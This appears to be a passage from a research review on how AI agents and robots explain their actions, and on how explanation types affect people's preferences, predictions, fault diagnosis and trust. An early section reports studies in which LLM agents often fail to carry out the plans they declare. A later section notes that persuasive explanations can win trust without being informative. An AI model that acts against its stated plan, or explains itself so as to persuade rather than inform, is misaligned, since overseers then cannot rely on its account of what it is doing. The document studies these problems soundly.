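One of the flawed plans put two currency transactions into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction, and none of the participants who had to use the original plan got a correct result. Letting people edit this plan raised the success rate to between 10% and 13%, but editing also made the three plans without flaws worse on average. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Current models make far fewer planning mistakes, but using a better model doesn't help people spot the mistakes that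 remain.

An agent can also depart from the plan it has shown. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents based on three open-weight models write a plan and then choose their actions one at a time. The agents could see the plan but were not forced to follow it. The researchers counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. Depending on the model and the type of task, agents followed between 12% and 68% of their plans. For plans with more than ten steps, they followed between none and about a third, though some combinations of model and task type had very few plans of this length.

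Software can make an agent keep to the type of plan it has chosen. When Oota and colleagues did this, success on simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. Some of the improvement may have come from trying several plans and keeping the most promising result, as the method that worked best on these tasks did.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) tested programming agents in eight settings, including one with no plan, one with the steps in a different order and one with regular reminders of the plan. Felder and colleagues report that, across 16,991 runs, appropriate plans helped the agents solve more problems, poor plans were worse than no plan, and the agents often strayed from their plans.

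### When the next step is not enough

Telling people what an agent will do next doesn't always explain its current action. "I'm going to charge" works because people already know why robots charge. When the warehouse robot Tom drove to another shelf for no obvious reason, it was getting out of Jerry's way, and naming Tom's next destination wouldn't have revealed that. The shirt-washing robot also has to tell an owner who has never heard of soaking that it helps remove dirt.

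Forecasts can also be wrong, and longer ones are more likely to be. If each step has a 95% chance of going as planned, independently of the others, a forecast of four steps is correct 81% of the time and a forecast of ten steps only 60%. The parcel robot might find the lift out of order and have to hand the parcel to the second robot instead. Its forecast, "I'll take the lift", would then be false, although its stated goal, "I want the parcel to arrive", would still be true. The robot could have added "if the lift is working" or announced only its next step. It should also tell people when its plan changes, because someone may be waiting upstairs.

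A forecast can be accurate and still describe a bad plan. Suppose the robot's faulty gauge reads low when the battery is nearly full. The robot says that it will charge, take the lift and hand over the parcel, and then does so. People could rely on the announcement to make their own plans, but they wouldn't learn from it that the trip to the charger was unnecessary.

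## Which explanations people prefer

Researchers usually study preferences by showing people what an agent did and asking them to choose between or rate several explanations. The results conflict most on goal-based explanations. In an experiment with a kitchen robot, people rated them as nearly useless, but in an experiment with cars, people preferred explanations that seemed to mention a goal.

### When people want an explanation

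People are more likely to want an explanation when an agent surprises them. Wang and colleagues gave each of 33 people three to six descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the robot to explain itself. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

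Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no", so this doesn't mean that people were 3.3 times as likely to want an explanation. If s is the surprise rating, the fitted formula is

odds = 0.22 × 3.3ˢ

This gives a 42% chance that someone who isn't surprised at all (s = 1) wants an explanation, rising to 71% at s = 2 and 89% at s = 3. The estimate is rough, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people and every scene contained something odd. It is a poor guide to how often people want explanations of routine behaviour.

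An agent's failures also make people want explanations. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a video of a robot that failed to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the viewers didn't know that. The six versions of the video differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. Viewers of every version thought the robot should explain why it had failed, but their other questions depended on what they had seen. If the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. If it kept moving its arm, they wanted to know what it was trying to do. If it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour.

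When a robot fails, people want to know how to fix it. Participants in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) instead wanted to understand how the robot saw the world when it did something unexpected that wasn't a failure. They asked for enough detail to understand this, but also welcomed explanations simple enough for anyone. The parcel robot's companion hasn't seen a failure, so instructions for repairing a battery wouldn't help much.

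Someone may also want an explanation of normal behaviour. *A Taxonomy of Explanation Types and Need Indicators in Human–Agent Collaborations* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) sorts what makes people want an explanation into the agent's behaviour, the user's mental state and external entities. For example, an anxious sender might ask why the parcel robot is charging even if it charges every afternoon.

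Explanations can become less welcome when an agent gives them day after day. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes a health-support system that children with diabetes used for two and a half to three months. The system sometimes explained its suggestions in terms of its reasoning, sometimes in terms of emotions, and sometimes not at all. The children followed its task suggestions more often when it gave no explanation, a result the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't account for.

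### Explaining how to make pancakes and fight fires

One of the first direct comparisons was the 2010 pancake experiment by Broekens and colleagues. They asked 30 people to rate explanations of 11 actions by a simulated cook. Ten people rated nearest goals, ten rated enabling beliefs and ten rated next steps. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, report the average usefulness, from 1 to 5, for ten of the actions:

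| Type of action | Nearest goal | Enabling belief | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several steps in any order (*all*) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One of several alternatives (*one*) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| A step in a fixed order (*seq*) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Goals were slightly better explanations overall, averaging 3.0 across the ten actions, compared with 2.6 for beliefs and 2.3 for next steps. But the next step was the best explanation for actions that the cook could do in any order. Oddly, it was the worst for actions in a fixed order, where the next step depends most directly on the current one.

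None of the scores is high, perhaps because each explanation contained only one item. When participants marked the items in the cook's goal-plan tree that they would include in their own explanations, they chose 1.7 on average, often including both a belief and a goal. Broekens and colleagues concluded that every action seemed to need at least one item in addition to its nearest goal.

Harbers and colleagues compared this experiment with two about firefighting. In one, eight navy instructors chose the explanations they thought would best help trainees understand 12 actions by simulated crew members. In the other, 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting chose the explanations that helped them most with 16 actions by a simulated fire chief. Averaged over the actions, the instructors chose a goal 75% of the time and a belief 25%. The newcomers chose a belief 64% of the time, a goal 32%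 and the next step 5%.

The pancake raters, who all knew how to make pancakes, also preferred goals to beliefs. Harbers and colleagues therefore suggest that familiarity with the task may explain the difference. Beliefs are usually harder to guess than goals, so a newcomer may learn more from them. Experts may pay more attention to the overall purpose, or may not realise that trainees can already work out the goal.

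But the two firefighting experiments also used different types of action. The instructors judged only steps that had to be taken in a fixed order and steps that could be taken in any order. For these two types, the newcomers chose a goal 48% of the time and a belief 43%, so they differed much less from the instructors. Their strong preference for beliefs came from the other types. They chose a belief 85% of the time when the fire chief had picked one of several alternatives, and 97% of the time when the action was necessary only under a certain condition.

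This makes sense because the condition distinguishes the times when the agent acts from the times when it doesn't. The parcel robot turns to its charger only when its battery is low, so these results support mentioning the battery to someone who doesn't know the robot.

### Children and their parents

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, tested whether children and adults prefer different explanations. At a camp for children with type 1 diabetes, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents listened to a small humanoid robot describe nine things it had done to help a fictional boy. For each action, the robot gave one explanation based on a belief and one based on a goal, and participants had to choose the one that best helped them understand the action.

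For example, the robot told Jimmy to take sugar because his blood sugar was too low. The belief-based explanation was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct this himself. The goal-based explanation was that the robot wanted to teach him how to cope with it.

Both children and parents preferred goal-based explanations. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median parent for seven, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Kaptein suggests that adults particularly want to know the aim of any instruction they receive. Another possibility is that the children were keener to understand the robot as a character, and to make sense of its beliefs they had to see the situation from its point of view.

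The participants lived with diabetes or had a child who did, so their preference for goals is consistent with the idea that familiarity matters. But the two explanations overlapped, because someone who hears that Jimmy can't treat low blood sugar can easily guess that the robot wants to teach him. The parcel robot's "My battery is at 30%" reveals its goal much less clearly. Participants also had to choose one explanation, so we can't tell whether they would have liked to hear both.

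### Combining circumstances with goals

Wang and colleagues gave people more options. For each unexpected action in the kitchen, participants rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Key circumstances | 4.38 | 0.87 |
| Key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 | 1.01 |
| An extensive list of beliefs | 3.88 | 1.09 |
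| An extensive list of intentions | 3.34 | 1.20 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 | 0.89 |
| The action itself | 1.53 | 0.88 |

People rated the high-level goal only slightly better than a statement of what the robot was doing. Extra detail lowered ratings much less. Adding a redundant action to the key circumstances lowered the score by 0.32 points, and listing the robot's beliefs at length instead lowered it by 0.50. Ratings also had a larger standard deviation for the long lists than for the short explanation of the key circumstances.

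Wang and colleagues describe the explanations people preferred as stating both the intention behind the confusing action and the relevant circumstances. In the dishwasher example, these are the plan to open the door and the fact that it is closed. The high-level goal of loading the dishwasher would also apply if the robot had gone to the cups first, so it does not explain the robot's choice.

The participants were volunteers from academic institutions, 70% of them aged 25 to 34, and they read about the robot instead of watching it. Goals scored much better in a larger survey by Kopecka, Such and Luck, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*. They asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw one explanation per action, seven of each type. For instance, the belief-based explanation for preparing a meal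 was that it was close to a usual mealtime.

Dividing the median total for each type by seven gives these scores:

| Type of explanation | Score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Belief and goal | 6.0 |
| Belief | 5.4 |
| Goal | 5.1 |
| The action itself | 2.9 |

About 64% of participants rated the combined explanations highest or tied for highest. The difference between belief and goal explanations wasn't statistically significant. Belief explanations scored slightly higher when Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's score for restating the action, to adjust for people who rate everything highly.

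People with a more positive attitude to the robot gave higher ratings to all four types of explanation, including those that only repeated what the robot had done. Ratings of explanations therefore partly reflect how people feel about the robot.

Combined explanations also contained more information than the others. Kopecka and colleagues didn't test explanations with two beliefs or two goals, so it's hard to tell whether people liked the combination or just the extra information. The kitchen survey suggests that more information alone doesn't make an explanation better liked, since people preferred a few relevant circumstances to a long list. The two surveys support an answer such as "my battery is at 30%, and I want to deliver this parcel without breaking down".

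### Explaining what a car did

The most detailed evidence in favour of goals comes from the driving experiment by Gyevnar and colleagues. It avoided a weakness of most such experiments, in which the researchers write the explanations themselves and may happen to write better ones for some types than for others. Here, 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained what a blue car had done. They answered four questions about each scene:

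- **Description:** what did the car do?
- **Purpose:** why did it take these actions and not others to reach its goal?
- **Influences:** how did the situation influence it?
- **Changes:** what changes to the scene would make it act differently?

Another 382 people then rated the answers, except for the plain descriptions. They judged how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a quality score. Each of the 986 explanations received at least five evaluations.

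Raters scored answers to the questions about purpose and influences higher than answers about changes to the scene, by an estimated 0.09 for purpose (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13) and 0.10 for influences (0.05 to 0.14). These effects are small compared with the differences between individual explanations of the same type. In a scene where the car turned right and stopped at a crossing, one explanation of its purpose was that it wanted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe, which raters gave 4.8 out of 5. They gave 2.06 to another explanation of its purpose, that the car "just followed the directions".

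The question about purpose had no advantage over the question about influences. The evidence for goals comes from a different analysis, in which raters judged how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. This judgement predicted quality better than any other feature they rated, including how much an explanation dealt with other traffic or with the road and traffic laws. Gyevnar and colleagues checked this by removing one feature at a time from their statistical model and comparing the fit, where a lower score is better. The score was 14,262 without purpose, 14,139 without the road and traffic laws, and 14,108 without other traffic.

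Even among answers to questions about influences or changes, raters preferred those that seemed to mention a purpose. Such answers could include a purpose because people mixed the types freely, and 73% of the rated explanations contained at least two. For example, "the car stopped to let pedestrians cross" mentions both a circumstance and a goal.

The same people judged both purpose and quality, which may have strengthened the link between the two, because a rater who liked an explanation might have given it high marks for everything. The experiment measured only how good the explanations seemed. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that mention a purpose help people predict what a car will do.

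### Counterfactuals that people can act on

The counterfactual question in the driving experiment was about changes to the scene, so the low scores for counterfactuals apply only to altered-state ones, such as that the car would have sped up if there had been no pedestrians. Comparisons with worse alternatives came under *purpose*, the question of why the car had acted as it did and not otherwise. The results therefore don't show that people dislike hearing why the alternatives were worse, and Winikoff's 2026 experiment found some evidence that people prefer contrastive answers.

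In simpler settings, people have liked altered-state counterfactuals. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a program that judged whether people had drunk too much to drive. Participants were more satisfied when told that someone would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol than when told that five units had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a car as an agent with goals, so they expect a different kind of explanation from it. But the examples also differ in whether the listener could act on the explanation, since a driver can drink less next time but someone watching a car can't remove the pedestrians.

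Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, found that this matters in buildings that control their own lights, doors and speakers. They showed 17 people six confusing scenes in homes and offices and asked them to rank three options for each: a causal explanation, which cited the circumstances, an altered-state counterfactual, and no explanation. In one scene, the brightness was 70%. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual was that the brightness would be 100% if a device were connected to the projector.

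Neither type won overall. Causal explanations came first slightly more often, but they also came last more often than counterfactuals did. Having no explanation was generally the least popular option. The preferences depended on the situation:

- Under time pressure, people preferred causal explanations.
- When people wanted to change what the system was doing, they preferred counterfactuals, especially those that described something they could do.
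- People who had said beforehand that they liked short explanations and solutions tended to choose counterfactuals, while those who liked longer explanations and reasons tended to choose causal ones.

Participants rated causal explanations much higher than counterfactuals for clear language (4.24 versus 2.94 out of 5), but about the same for useful content (3.53 versus 3.65). The counterfactuals came from a fixed template and could be awkward. For example, participants read that a locked door would be open "if it was not before 8:30 a.m." Better wording might therefore make counterfactuals more popular without changing their content.

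The causal explanations weren't always good. When a speaker stayed off, the explanation was that no rule had run, which gives a user almost no useful information. Trapp and colleagues recruited the 17 participants through personal contacts. Participants favoured causal explanations most in the first two scenes, so practice may have affected the results as well as time pressure.

A companion holding the lift for the parcel robot needs a quick reason for its turn, such as the low battery, whereas an office manager who wants fewer detours would find the 45% threshold more useful.

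### Why goals scored so differently

People found a high-level goal nearly useless in explanations of a kitchen robot but valued signs of purpose in explanations of a car. One possible reason is that they already knew the robot's goal but not the car's. In the kitchen example, the user has just asked the robot to put the cups in the dishwasher. The people who wrote the driving explanations knew the car's destination, but the people who rated them did not, so mentioning the car's purpose could tell the raters something new. Gyevnar and colleagues similarly suggest that preferences might depend on how easily people can infer an agent's goal.

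The household survey fits this idea. Its participants had given the robot no orders and saw only a short statement of what it had done. They rated goals 5.1 out of 7, about 70% of the way up the scale, compared with about 15% for the high-level goal in the kitchen.

The older experiments fit less well. People who know how to make pancakes should find the cook's goals easy to infer, yet they rated goals above beliefs. The families at the diabetes camp also preferred goals, even though the robot had told them that it was trying to help Jimmy. But in both cases the explanation gave the goal directly above the action. The families could know that the robot was trying to help Jimmy without knowing that it was trying to teach him about low blood sugar at that moment. People's preferences may depend on whether they already know the particular goal in the explanation, and they are most likely to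 know a high-level goal.

Other differences between the kitchen and driving experiments could also explain the results:

- **Detail.** The kitchen explanation gave a high-level goal and nothing else, while most of the driving explanations mixed types. An explanation that the car stopped to keep pedestrians safe also reveals that there were pedestrians.
- **Comparison.** Participants in the kitchen survey rated the goal alongside five other explanations of the same action, four of which said much more. This may have made it look worse than it would have on its own.
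- **Alternatives.** The driving experiment found that questions about purpose produced better explanations than questions about changes to the scene, but not better ones than questions about influences. The kitchen survey had no counterfactuals. Goals may have done well in one experiment partly because the competition was weaker.
- **Wording.** Ordinary people wrote the driving explanations in their own words, whereas the kitchen explanations followed categories that the researchers had chosen.

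The idea that prior knowledge explains the difference is untested, because neither experiment varied what people knew about the goal while keeping the explanations the same. A simple test could have half the participants hear the sender tell the parcel robot to deliver the parcel, while the other half only see the robot turn towards its charger. Both groups would then rate the explanations "my battery is at 30%", "I want to deliver this parcel" and "I want enough charge for the trip". If prior knowledge matters, hearing the order should lower the rating of the second explanation much more than the ratings of the other two.

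## Which explanations help people predict and diagnose an agent

People can rate an explanation highly without learning from it how an agent works. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, showed 60 people ten crashes by a simulated self-driving car. Everyone saw which earlier action the car should have changed, and half also saw what it should have done instead. All 60 then looked at nine new crashes without explanations. People who had seen the alternatives identified the action to change in 42.59% of cases, against 42.22% for the others. They worked out how to prevent the crash in 17.03% of cases, against 18.5%. Yet they rated their explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the car.

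Few experiments still give people a task with a right answer. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Those studies often ask only for ratings, which can change with the wording of a question or with who answers it.

### Tasks with right answers

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compares several tasks that researchers can use. For the parcel robot, they might look like this:

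| Task | Question | Explanation that gives away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Which way will the robot turn? | "I'm going to the charger." |
| Name the goal | Is it trying to deliver the parcel, save energy or avoid people? | "I want to deliver the parcel." |
| Name the next subgoal | What is it trying to get done in the next few minutes? | "I'm going to charge." |
| Change the decision | What would have to be different for it to go straight to the address? | "If my battery had been above 45%, I would have gone straight there." |

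Asking people to predict an agent's next action gives the answers that are easiest to check, but people can sometimes guess them, and one action reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds. Asking them to name the agent's goal tests a broader understanding, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal. Asking about subgoals falls between the two, but researchers have not agreed on how to decide what an agent's subgoal is.

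The last column limits which types of explanation a task can compare. If the robot has just said that it wants to deliver the parcel, asking people for its goal only tests whether they were listening, so researchers can't use that task to measure how much goal-based explanations help. "My battery is at 30%" doesn't give away any of the four answers, so researchers can test this state-based explanation with all four tasks.

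A prediction task can cover the situation in the explanation or a new one. In *ReShap* (2026), participants see a readable version of an agent's policy and work out which action it produces in a given state. This tests whether they can follow rules they can see. Predicting the agent's action in a new situation is harder because people have to decide which parts of the explanation still apply.

People asked to predict an agent's behavior may instead predict what they would do themselves. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants are told to guess a language model's answer to a follow-up question even if they think that answer is wrong. They guess once without the model's explanation and once with it, so the researchers can see what the explanation changed.

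### Guessing the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

Towers and colleagues used the goal task to compare four explanations. In Ms. Pacman, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase, and an energy pill makes it possible to eat the ghosts for a while. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each
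- **Survive:** half a point for each step without losing a life
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each step alive

A hundred people saw situations from the game, each with an explanation, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. The explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence giving its next action, or a saliency map made with SARFA, which had helped chess players solve puzzles. Each person answered four questions with each type of explanation, and guessing would have given 25% accuracy.

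| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated help with understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing on all four goals only when they had the video. With it, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with five to nine for each of the other explanations.

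People were often overconfident. They felt confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, but those answers were no better than guesses. When shown the next action, they were right 29% of the time when they felt unconfident and 21% when they felt very confident. They also rated the next action almost as helpful as the video, although it led to far fewer correct answers. They rated reward forecasts the least helpful, although these led to the second-highest accuracy. Confidence broadly rose with accuracy only for the video.

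The results also depended on the goal:

- **Video.** People recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. They often mistook the second for the first, probably because the two strategies overlap.
- **Reward forecast.** Accuracy was 50.5% for the agent that tried to lose a life and close to chance for the others. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it.
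- **Next action.** Accuracy was 46.5% for the agent that tried to survive and close to chance for the others. People may simply have found survival a plausible goal. They chose it in 144 of 400 answers, so they would have been right about 36% of the time for that agent even if they had ignored the explanations.
- **Saliency map.** The most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the neural network disagreed about which features mattter for a goal, which would mislead people consistently.

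The task favoured explanations that show what happens over a longer period, such as the video and the forecast, over the saliency map and the next action, which each concern a single move. The experiment also had no group that watched ordinary clips of the agent. People might have learned as much from any recording of it, even one of a dissimilar situation. Some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the introductory questions.

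### Predicting a robot in an entrance hall

Love and colleagues left their greeting robot in the university entrance hall for four days to test how well people could predict it. The analysis covers 92 people who were meeting it for the first time. On the robot's tablet, they saw a photo of the moment when it had decided whom to address, along with one of three texts:

- **The decision:** the robot had tried to get person A to talk to it.
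- **The decision and a reason:** it had done so because A was looking at it.
- **The decision, the reason and an altered-state counterfactual:** if A had not been looking at it, it would have tried person B.

Participants then imagined that someone had joined the scene and predicted what the robot would do. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. The average score was 0.06 for people who had read only the decision, 0.23 for those who had also read a reason, and 0.03 for those who had read the counterfactual as well.

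Love and colleagues conclude that a reason helped people predict the robot and that adding the counterfactual removed the gain. Both effects were small. In their statistical models, the type of text accounted for 7% of the variation in scores across all three groups, and 10% across the two groups that got a reason. The effects look even smaller in the averages. The reason raised the average score by only a fifth of a standard deviation, which was about 0.9 within each group. With about 30 people per group, a simple comparison of the averages wouldn't distinguish that increase from chance.

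The gain may have been lost because people had more to read. Love treats this as a hypothesis for future experiments in *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*. The counterfactual may also have misled people about what the robot wanted. Someone who reads that the robot would have addressed person C if C had been more interested might conclude that it preferred C and settled for A.

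The counterfactual also didn't match the question very well, because it described a change to someone already in the photo, while participants had to predict the effect of adding someone new. Similarly, the parcel robot's 45% threshold would help a manager predict tomorrow's trip at 60% battery, but not what the robot will do if there is a queue at the charger.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also found little benefit from ordinary altered-state counterfactuals. It tested them on people making decisions with the help of an AI model and could not confirm the benefits reported in earlier work. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values did improve understanding compared with no explanation. The model gave advice and was not an agent, but the difference between a single value and a range could matter for agents too. If the parcel robot says that it would have gone straight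 to the address with its battery at 60%, people can't tell whether it would do the same at 50%. They could if it gave a range, such as anything above 45%.

### Showing outcomes together with rewards

Amitai and colleagues compared their videos of what a simulated car would have done after taking another action with bars that divide the car's expected reward by type, and with a display that combined the two. Participants watched three cars with different priorities and judged, for instance, whether each one gave more weight to high speed or to changing lanes. In one experiment, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation, and in another, 49 people saw all three.

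| Display | Correct, one display per person | Correct, all explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Driving clips without an explanation | 31% | not tested |
| Outcome of the other action | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcome and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

In both experiments, people were significantly more accurate with the combined display than with either explanation alone. But when the 49 people in one experiment ranked the explanations, 26 put the combination last, and one of them called it "too confusing". The outcome video was the favourite, with 28 first places, but it led to the lowest accuracy of the three. In the other experiment, people who saw no explanation had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

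Outcomes and rewards can plausibly complement each other. A simulation of the parcel robot breaking down in the corridor shows what could happen if it went directly, and the expected penalty for failure shows how much that possibility weighed in its decision. But the combined display also included bars for the action the robot didn't choose, which neither explanation had on its own, and part of the improvement may have come from these extra bars. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret, because guessing would give 50% if each question offered only two answers.

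An earlier experiment found that combining explanations can help with one task and hinder another. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, divided 124 people with no background in AI into groups that saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. An agent in a simple strategy game made 14 decisions about which of four objects to attack. Participants predicted each attack before seeing the agent's choice and any explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

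People who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who had seen neither. Because of its random exploration during training, the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, since 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen them.

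No explanation was consistently best for predicting the agent, and no group improved with practice. For three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted least accurately and people with neither predicted most accurately. In one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. When the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than chance.

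Combining explanations may have worked better for the cars because the tasks differed. Amitai and colleagues' participants could look back at the explanations while they answered, whereas people in the strategy game had to apply what they remembered to a new decision within a time limit.

### Finding out what went wrong

Someone standing next to a stuck robot may have to get it moving again. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked 70 non-experts to diagnose a simulated robot that had failed to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. There were six possible causes, such as an object that was hidden or too far away, and participants had to identify both the cause and a solution. They first did this for six failures without explanations. For the next 12 failures, they got no explanation or one of four kinds:

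| What the explanation contained | Example |
|---|---|
| The failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| The failed action and its context | It could not find the object because the object was hidden. |
| The failed action and recent history | It had finished scanning the area but could not find the object. |
| All three | It had finished scanning the area but could not find the object because the object was hidden. |

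People were better at identifying the cause of a failure when the explanation included context than when it gave only the failed action or when they got no explanation. Explanations with context also helped people find a solution more than no explanation did. Explanations with history were better than no explanation on both measures, but the experiment didn't establish that they were better than explanations without history.

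Das and colleagues recommend that explanations include both context and history, which helped most clearly with internal faults that people couldn't see. In another experiment with 41 people, set in an office instead of a kitchen, explanations generated by a neural network worked about as well as those the researchers wrote.

An explanation that says an object is hidden almost states the cause of the failure, so asking people to find a solution tests their understanding better than asking them to name the cause. If the parcel robot were stuck outside the lift and said only "I can't get into the lift", its companion would have to look for the reason. Adding "because a trolley is blocking the door" would give the reason and suggest what to do.

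An agent can also have a fault that hasn't yet caused a visible failure. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders, a game in which a ship shoots at rows of aliens. One agent couldn't see its own ship, but it scored almost as well as the other. Thirty people watched both agents play, and 57% identified the faulty one. They then saw altered-state counterfactuals, images that a program had changed just enough for the agent to choose another action. Afterwards, 90% identified the faulty agent, and 60% could also say what it couldn't see, which none had managed before.

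For another 30 people, the program searched a recording of 25 million real game frames and showed the most similar frame in which the agent had acted differently. Their accuracy fell from 63% to 47%, although a drop this size could be due to chance. The recorded frames often differed from the original in irrelevant ways, such as an extra alien on the other side of the screen. The generated images suited the fault unusually well, because the ship never moved in any image generated for the faulty agent. Participants also saw a chart of their own earlier judgements before giving their final answer, and some said it had influenced them, so the generated images may not account for all of the improvement.

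When an LLM agent fails, the fault is often somewhere in a long log. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) asked ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs to diagnose failed programming agents. Each person saw one failure with only the raw log, another with the log and an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and another with a structured report. The report contained a diagram of the run, an explanation of the cause, recommended fixes and a description of what would have led to success.

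| Participants | Raw log | Language model's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who found the cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Others who found the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |

The report also helped people propose better fixes, but this is less surprising because it contained recommendations. The experiment can't show which part of the report helped people find the cause. Eighteen of the 32 failures that Joshi collected happened because the agent used up its permitted attempts without making progress. People can easily miss this in a log, though they readily understand it once they read about it in a report.

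### When ratings match accuracy

People's ratings of explanations sometimes match how much the explanations help them. In Joshi's experiment, people's confidence rose with their accuracy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes explanations of when a team of agents does a task, why it didn't do one and what it will do next. Users answered more questions correctly with these than with a simpler kind of explanation, and also rated them higher. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports a small study of a strategy game. People who had a diagram of the causes behind an agent's action scored 8 out of 8 on predicting its behaviour, better than those without it, and mostly rated the explanations positively.

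These three experiments compared an explanation with a raw log, a less complete explanation or a control condition. People may be able to tell when an explanation is much more informative than the alternative. Their ratings were less reliable when Towers and colleagues compared explanations that all looked informative. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews wider research on AI explanations and likewise finds that people's impressions of an explanation don't necessarily match its practical benefit.

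### Separating the type from everything else

Most of these experiments changed several things besides the type of explanation. In the Ms. Pacman experiment, the explanations came as a video, an image, a sentence, and a sentence with a graph. The video could have succeeded because it showed what comes next, or because it was a video. Testing a written account of the same events would help separate the two. The medium can matter even when the content doesn't change. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared text, audio and no explanation among 38 people working with an agent, and found signs that the medium affected how they rated their bond with the agent.

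In the entrance hall, everyone who read a counterfactual also read more text than those given only a reason. Giving another group a second reason as long as the counterfactual would have shown whether the extra text alone was enough to remove the gain.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that an explanation helps when it gives people a fact they need for the task and don't already have. Reward bars helped people judge a car's priorities, and context helped them work out why a robot was stuck. The idea also fits SARFA's very different results in two games. In chess, players had to find a good move, and SARFA's map highlighted the pieces involved in it. In Ms. Pacman, people had to name a long-term goal, and a map of what influenced a single move gave them little information about that goal.

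## How explanations change trust and teamwork

An explanation can make people trust an agent more without helping them judge when to trust it. Suppose the parcel robot's companion can overrule it and send it straight to the address. The companion should let the robot charge if the battery really is at 30%, but overrule it if the gauge is faulty and the battery is nearly full. Trust is warranted when it rises for a reliable agent and falls for an unreliable one.

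Two hypothetical explanations show why this matters for experiments. A persuasive one makes the companion accept most turns to the charger, whether or not they are necessary, while an informative one helps the companion tell necessary turns from unnecessary ones.

| Explanation | Needed turns accepted | Needless turns accepted | Right decisions if 95% of turns are needed | Right decisions if 50% are needed |
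|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 59% | 50% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 86% | 50% |
| Informative | 80% | 30% | 80% | 75% |

The persuasive explanation doesn't help the companion spot a needless turn. It still leads to more correct decisions than the other explanations when the robot is nearly always right, because the companion overrules the robot less often. In an experiment where the agent never makes a mistake, the most persuasive explanation will always look best.

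### Full and contrastive explanations

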